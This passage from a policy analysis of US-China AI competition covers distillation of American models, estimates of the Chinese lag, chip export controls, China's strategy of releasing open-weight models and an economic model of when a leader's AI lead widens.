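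Published research is the hardest channel to close, because rivals can learn what is possible from even a short announcement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, and some used several times less training compute.

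This kind of copying keeps a follower close but does little to help it catch up. Even a developer that understood a new method on launch day would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Knowledge also flows the other way, since American researchers read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models.

Staff movement currently favours the leader. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. It suggests this is one reason the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If Washington made it harder for them to stay, some of the know-how it is trying to protect would go to China.

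American companies sell some of what Chinese developers need. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. tilmanr and Schaeffer also list practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts repeatedly while software scores the results.

Compute is the easiest channel for a single government to restrict, because the best AI chips are American designs. It is also where China is weakest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still own far more chips, and better ones. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown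 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

An American ally can use most of these channels openly, so it has less to fear from a crackdown on China. But it depends on Washington's goodwill, and it could lose access to chips and models at about the same time if the alliance broke down.

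### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They built 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes this project and several others.

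The method is attractive to a developer with few chips. The teacher's owner has already paid to find out how to solve a hard problem, and the student can learn from the solution many times. Distillation also takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

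Skills with a clear pattern transfer best. A small model can learn how to set out a proof, but it has less room for facts. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A student model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, the same student scored 49.1% against the teacher's 71.5%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

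Long tasks are also hard to teach by having a student model copy successful solutions, because it sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. The follower has to build the practice tasks and supply the compute for this training itself.

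Distillation alone cannot put the student ahead of its teacher, because the teacher's answers contain only what the teacher can already do. A developer can still make a student more reliable than its teacher on a narrow task by checking the answers and discarding the wrong ones, or combine the strengths of several teachers by distilling from all of them. But any ability beyond the teachers' comes from the follower's own checking or training. Distillation also cannot begin until the teacher exists, and the leader may keep its strongest models to itself.

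Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes compute go several times further, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If the gain were fourfold, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had two-fifths.

### How much Chinese developers depend on American models

For its November 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software that automates it and specialists who prepare the data. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, although it does not tell companies in its documents to distil American models.

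This is good evidence that the practice is common, but weak evidence that it explains the quality of the best Chinese models. The papers that Reuters describes used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as teachers to improve particular skills in student models such as Qwen. Many of the students were small models meant for cheap everyday use, which a government promoting adoption would want even if it were not trying to reach the frontier.

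The American companies' disclosures are more directly relevant to frontier models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington policy group in October 2026, collects Anthropic's figures for exchanges with Claude that the company attributes to four Chinese developers: over 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The Alibaba exchanges took place over about six weeks in spring 2026 and concentrated on reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

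These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they cover different periods. The reported counts also do not match the quality of the models very well. Moonshot made Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of July 2026, with about an eighth as many reported exchanges as Alibaba. DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, has by far the fewest. Anthropic may have missed many exchanges, and a few well-chosen ones may be more useful than millions of routine ones, but the counts do not suggest that a developer's success depends mainly on how much it takes from Claude.

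An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. The best way to find out how much distillation matters would be to cut it off and see how the lag changes.

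### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations estimated the lag in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and followed with *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Epoch AI (2026) compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and most of which are now Chinese. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* gives the lowest figure, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the most recent.

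| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder | Open models, as estimated by UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Flanders-China | Kimi K3, released in July | A couple of weeks |
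| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December | 93 days behind one American model |

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is the more convincing of the two because, although it works for a government with an interest in the result, it chose its tests before seeing any scores, which DeepSeek was not obliged to do.

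Kimi K3's results varied just as much. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at designing the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a harder 41-task test, those American models reached the most serious level of attack in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

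Distillation could explain why Chinese models do better on well-known benchmarks than on unfamiliar ones, since Epoch AI notes that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. But developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks without distillation, so these results do not prove that Chinese developers used it.

A short lag can also hide a large capability gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But in between, Anthropic had launched the much stronger Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. An army choosing its defences would care far more about that difference than about the four-month lag.

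The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a model and grows until the next release, so estimates made just after a launch tend to be low. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then rose to 9 by November 2025. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points.

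Some widely reported figures for the gap between US and Chinese models measure differences in test scores, not time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). As with MMLU, differences in scores can make two models look closer than they are.

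Independent estimates for 2026 put the lag behind released American models at roughly four to eight months. Claims of a few weeks hold only for certain tasks, and the lag behind models that American companies have not released is longer.

### November 2026 as a test

By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described both changes as attacks on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

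The Business Times reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule was only a week old, so it can hardly have caused the delay.

The larger effects are predictions. The same source said that the chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, which is only one month more than the lag CAISI measured in April.

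One late model is weak evidence that the American rule did harm. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's previous large model, and a project that size could easily run late without any American interference. Chinese companies also have reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope to get the rule relaxed, and to play it down to investors. Releases continued after the rule took effect, though both companies involved must have done most of the work before then. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was available by early December.

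The rule already seems to be affecting the market for rented chips. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. The search for new customers is the stronger sign that data centres expect to lose Chinese business, because prices can fall for many reasons.

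If Moonshot's forecast came true, the damage would be serious but limited. Suppose each of its models is five months behind on the day of release. If it releases a new model every six months, its lag grows to 11 months before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. China as a whole would do better than this because its developers release models at different times. But it would do worse if the shortage of compute also made each new model weaker.

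If the restrictions hold, and distillation and rented chips matter as much as Washington thinks, CAISI's tests in 2027 should show the Chinese lag growing well beyond eight months. If the lag stays between four and eight months, Chinese developers have relied less on America than their critics believe.

### Can China replace American chips?

A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chips sooner. They do help Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, find customers. A developer that could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had little reason to put up with an unfamiliar Chinese alternative, but now it may have no choice. Huawei can then spend the revenue on improving its chips and software.

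Huawei's main problem is supply rather than a shortage of customers, since China still cannot freely buy the machines for making advanced chips. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, partly because China would struggle to expand production quickly. It was much less certain about the longer term.

Growth in Huawei's output helps China catch up only if it is faster than growth in American compute. Suppose China has a tenth of America's compute and America doubles its own every year. To draw level in three years, China would need 80 times as much as it has today. If it relied entirely on Huawei and tripled its compute every year, it would have 27 times as much, still only about a third of the American total. These growth rates are invented, but they show how China could increase chip production quickly and still be short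 of compute.

China can also get more out of the chips it has. According to DW (2026), American restrictions led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built on "good enough" technology. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If so, it can do the same work on fewer chips. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so its advantage is modest.

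More efficient methods help a follower most with applications. A factory that needs a competent model benefits when that model runs on a quarter of the chips. The benefit is smaller at the frontier, because the same methods also help the biggest spender. Epoch AI thinks the leaders may even find such methods faster, because testing them takes a lot of compute.

The objection is therefore stronger over ten years than over three, and it matters most if AGI comes late. Building chip factories also makes following much more expensive, because China has to pay for an industry whose products it had hoped to rent.

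## Giving models away to weaken the leader's lead

Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models without paying the developer. These developers have much less money than their American rivals, but giving models away can reduce what those rivals earn from similar models. The American companies need that income to pay for the next frontier model.

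### How a free model limits the leader's price

Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company earns $10 from a task with the leader's model and $9 with a free one that costs $1 to run. The company would keep $8 using the free model, so it would pay at most $2 for the leader's. Without the free model, it would pay up to $10. A model that is 10% worse can cut the most the leader could charge by 80%, even if no customer switches to it. The real effect is smaller, because American companies also compete with each other and could never charge the full $10.

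The leader can charge for a new model until a free equivalent appears, so its income depends on how far behind the follower is. A hypothetical model might cost $3 billion to develop and earn $500 million a month, after running costs, until then. If the follower took seven months, the model would earn $3.5 billion and pay for itself, but if the follower took five, it would earn $2.5 billion and lose $500 million. A follower therefore has to be close behind for its free models to do much damage.

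### What China can sell alongside free models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, people want more cars, so a carmaker would gain if petrol became a commodity, a cheap product available from many suppliers. "Commoditising the complement" means deliberately causing this, for instance by giving the complement away. Google gives phone makers its Android operating system and earns money from the advertising and app sales that follow.

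Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, argue that China can do something similar because its energy and infrastructure exports are strong. Free models increase demand for both. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services to developers who build on its free Qwen models, and its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, while those that also own data centres and applications can benefit from it.

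China's largest complement is manufacturing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how factories and robot makers can use open models cheaply and collect data on physical work, which developers then use to improve the models. American chip controls do little to stop this because they mainly target the chips for training frontier models. Phone and car makers also gain, since they can build in a capable model without paying for a licence. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once its weights are public.

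But customers do not have to buy the complements from China. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba earns nothing from the model or the cloud. The strategy works better when a customer buys the whole system from China, such as a factory robot with the model already installed.

### What the same job costs

Luong compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, when both scored 47 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) gives prices for two later models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3.

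| Source | Closed model, per million tokens | Open model, per million tokens | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong | GPT-5.2: $4.81 | Kimi K2.5: $1.20 | 4.0 |
| Osaji | GPT-5.5: $11.25 | Kimi K2.6: $1.71 | 6.6 |

A job using 100 million tokens would have cost $481 with GPT-5.2 and $120 with Kimi K2.5, for about the same quality on that index. With the later models, it would have cost $1,125 and $171, but the difference in quality was probably larger. On CAISI's program-rewriting test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 44%.

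To see what that difference is worth, suppose that the scores are success rates, that Kimi K2.6 would have done as well as DeepSeek's model, that each attempt uses a million tokens, and that a person has to redo every failure. GPT-5.5 costs $9.54 more per attempt but fails 34 percentage points less often, so it is cheaper overall if redoing a job costs more than about $28. Most programming jobs cost more than that to redo, so a software company should pay for GPT-5.5. On an easier job, where GPT-5.5 failed 5% of the time and Kimi K2.6 failed 7%, GPT-5.5 would be worth its price only if each failure cost more than $477.

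Prices per token can also exaggerate the saving, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was not always cheaper to use than the American GPT-5.4 mini, so customers who want a cheap model can sometimes find an American one.

### Who uses Chinese models

In late 2024, Chinese open models handled 1.2% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By late 2025, their share had risen to nearly 30%, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, users have downloaded Qwen models over a billion times and made more than 200,000 modified versions. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground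 to a cheaper, open alternative.

These figures are weak evidence of lost American income. A single company can download a model thousands of times, or download it once and serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a long contract does. OpenRouter also measures the amount of text rather than spending, so if Chinese models handled 30% of the text at a quarter of the price, they would receive only about 10% of the spending.

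On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China released a report after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

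Airbnb uses Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, the American company Anysphere used Moonshot's free Kimi model to build Composer 2, which it said could compete with top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost.

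The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that Chinese models could be even harder to remove, because companies can modify and rename them without disclosing where they came from. But a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops cooperating, so China's leverage comes mainly from future versions. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Replacing it would be expensive, but that would not give Beijing much power over the company. The evidence also comes from three companies that investigators chose, so it doesn't establish how common such use is.

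China may gain more influence in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of its Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises them help with AI. Cheung and Wang quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen, but using a Chinese model does not commit a country to Chinese rules.

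### Has this hurt the leading companies?

Brookings thinks cheap Chinese models are starting to challenge the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also describes both firms as trillion-dollar companies. Investors probably would not value them so highly if they expected free models to take most of their income.

Prices also rose, contrary to the theory. If Osaji and Luong use the same kind of average, GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.2, even though Chinese open models had been spreading quickly. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that American developers can still charge high prices for their newest models. In terms of the earlier example, customers seem willing to pay a lot for the last 10% of quality.

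The leaders also show no sign of running short of money for research. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, by an estimate Luong cites, and have announced almost twice as much for 2026. OpenAI's compute budget has grown even faster. This evidence is not conclusive. Much of the money comes from investors, who may be too optimistic, and the American developers might have earned even more without Chinese competition. Companies that rent out computing power can also profit when their customers run Chinese models. But if free models were depriving frontier research of money, spending should have slowed by now.

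### Company motives and state strategy

The House chairmen describe the release of open models as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point out that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models.

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek-R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that Z.ai also had to offer a model American customers could run themselves, because they did not trust a Chinese company enough to send their data to its servers.

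Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company with the leading model to publish it, but that a company lagging behind might do so "to stir things up". Moonshot later published Kimi K2, which Yang said was partly out of technical belief and partly a market tactic. He hoped other companies would build specialised products on the model, such as a legal assistant.

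Competition within China also lowers the prices companies can charge for access to their models, so they lose less by giving the models away. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes price wars in which ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and DeepSeek later cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%.

Another possible motive is the shortage of chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Chinese developers find it hard to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for users. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most models. However, Alibaba keeps its large Qwen 3 Max closed, and ByteDance, another of China's biggest technology companies, does the same with Doubao. The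 shortage may therefore explain smaller developers' choices better than Kotasthane and colleagues allow.

They find no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think Beijing decided to encourage open models after seeing how the world reacted to R1. Beijing also has a security reason to support them, because government offices, banks and the army can run a published model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Any harm to American companies is probably a welcome side effect rather than the original purpose. If so, Chinese companies will stop publishing their best models when it no longer suits their business, unless the state pays them to continue.

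### What the follower gives up

The most obvious drawback of giving models away is lost income. The House chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers want to start charging these users.

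Publishing also helps competitors. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares Chinese companies to a study group whose members learn from each other's releases. China as a whole avoids paying for the same work many times, but American companies benefit too. Luong notes that some Chinese advances in model design and training have become industry standards.

Finally, a developer cannot recall a published model or control what people do with it. The House chairmen say users can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Criminals could then use it against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this hardly threatens China's security, because few people have enough compute to use such large models at scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument is more reassuring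 about rival governments than about criminals, who can do a lot of damage with a few rented servers.

### Moves towards keeping the best models closed

Beijing began to reconsider open release in 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. That month, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Moonshot published Kimi K3, and Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

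On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must register exports of these technologies until the final rules take effect. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the rules would cover large models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and models among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion, but the draft exempts technology that is already public.

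The draft is stricter about dangerous uses than about open release. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. But companies that publish their technology would get automatic licences, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the ministry's spokesperson. Beijing is building a system that could stop a release, but by late October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release and overseas licensing.

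The proposed controls also would not cover access through websites, apps and paid connections to a company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company could therefore keep selling access to a model abroad even if it could not publish the weights. This would suit Alibaba's managers, who reportedly cared more than its engineers about income from paid access when the two groups disagreed over open release in January 2026.

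Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that China would start restricting its best models around late 2028. By then they expect a few large companies to dominate the Chinese market and foreign customers to depend more on Chinese cloud services. Under one option they describe, companies would sell access to a new model immediately but publish its weights six months later. If Chinese models were six months behind the American frontier at launch, the free versions would be a year behind, and American companies would have twice as long to charge high prices before a free equivalent appeared. China will probably have less reason to publish as it gets closer to the frontier, because its companies could then charge high prices themselves.

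## When early leads close and when they widen: an economic model

Cheap Chinese models can slow American developers down only if those developers depend on income from AI to stay ahead. That income could keep them ahead by paying for more chips, which lead to better models and then to more income. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models this kind of feedback mathematically. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time. The term describes the leader's resources, not whether it could or would use them to dominate anyone.

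Sytsma assumes that AGI already exists and can do any job a person can. His results therefore matter most to a state that doubts AGI will be decisive. A state that expects AGI to arrive late cannot use them to check its forecast.

### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model compares a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs, in four respects:

- Technology (x) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
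- Deployment (z) is how much labour the economy has per person once AI workers are added to human ones.
- Hardware (h) is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.
- Income (y) is output per person.

The symbol Δ stands for the gap between leader and follower. Sytsma measures gaps in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the two are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Three equations give the speed at which the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware change each year:

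d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: it shrinks if λx is negative and feeds itself if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
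| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI more widely improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because a country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The last term of the second equation is zero while hardware is plentiful, but slows the leader's deployment once its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware.

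While hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of the technology and labour gaps (Δy = Δx + Δz), provided capital costs the same in both places and investors respond quickly to higher productivity. A leader with twice the follower's technology and twice its labour per person then has four times its income. If investment responds slowly, the same leader starts with about 2.6 times the follower's income and approaches four times as it builds more factories and equipment.

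### When a lead fades

Suppose the leader's head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Only two equations then matter:

d(Δx)/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz

d(Δz)/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

To find out whether the gaps close, suppose that both change at the same constant rate s, so that d(Δx)/dt = s·Δx and d(Δz)/dt = s·Δz. Putting these into the equations gives (s − λx)·Δx = β·Δz and (s − λz)·Δz = ρ·Δx. Multiplying the two together and cancelling the gaps leaves:

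(s − λx)(s − λz) = βρ

This has two solutions, which add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. Both are real numbers because β and ρ are never negative. Any path the gaps can take combines the two rates, so the lead is sure to fade only if both are negative. Two numbers are both negative when their sum is negative and their product is positive, which gives Sytsma's conditions:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

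In words, the follower has to catch up in technology and deployment faster than the leads in each reinforce each other. λz is always negative in the simulations, so if λx is even slightly positive, λxλz is negative and the second condition fails. Any self-reinforcement in technology therefore makes the lead widen in this model.

### Two scenarios worked through

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress becomes hard and followers catch up easily. λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so βρ (0.005) is far below λxλz (0.0625). Solving for s gives −0.18 and −0.32. The slower rate determines how long the lead lasts, and at −0.18 the lead halves in about four years.

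In the "development flywheel", followers still catch up quickly, with λx and λz both at −0.2. But using AI improves it a great deal, and better AI spreads much faster, so β and ρ are both 0.9. βρ is 0.81, far more than λxλz at 0.04. The larger solution for s is 0.7, so the gap doubles in about a year.

Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio between leader and follower. A 10% lead in income would grow to 21% after one year and 46% after two. After four years, the leader's income would be more than four times the follower's. It would be more than a hundred times the follower's before the end of the sixth year if the leader never ran short of hardware. The leader pulls away because it learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy what it learns, which doesn't require AI to improve itself.

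### When hardware runs short

The leader would in fact run short of hardware long before then. Once it does, it can deploy AI only as fast as it adds capacity, and the important loop runs through money. Higher income pays for more hardware, the leader learns from running more AI, and better AI raises its income again. If investment responds quickly and followers tend to catch up in both technology and hardware, the lead widens when:

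βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side is the strength of the loop from income to hardware to better technology. The right side is the speed at which the leads in technology and hardware would fade without that loop. In the flywheel scenario, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still widens, but it now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one.

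A hardware shortage can also make a widening lead shrink. In a third scenario, which Sytsma calls the "stable gap", λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the gap would double about every five years. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01 and the right side of the condition is 0.015, so the gap closes, though it takes about 32 years to halve. A follower in this position benefits from anything that keeps its rival short of chips, electricity or the money to pay for them.

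### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table. He ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. Each run covered 20 years.

The lead faded in about 20% of runs, whatever the head start. In the rest it widened, but often slowly. Sytsma counted separately the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years:

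| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

When the lead widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded.

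A hundredfold gap would be far outside historical experience. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) estimates that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990. For two equal economies to end up a hundredfold apart in 20 years, the ratio between their incomes would have to grow about 26% a year. That is conceivable only if AI transforms economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that economies could grow 45% a year if AI could do all human work. After 20 years, a leader growing that fast would be about a hundred times richer than a follower growing at 15%, though the follower would also be 16 times richer than when it started.

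A hundredfold income gap would make competition almost hopeless for the follower. Sytsma points out that if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. Of the 82 that did so without it, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

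### Trying to stop a widening lead

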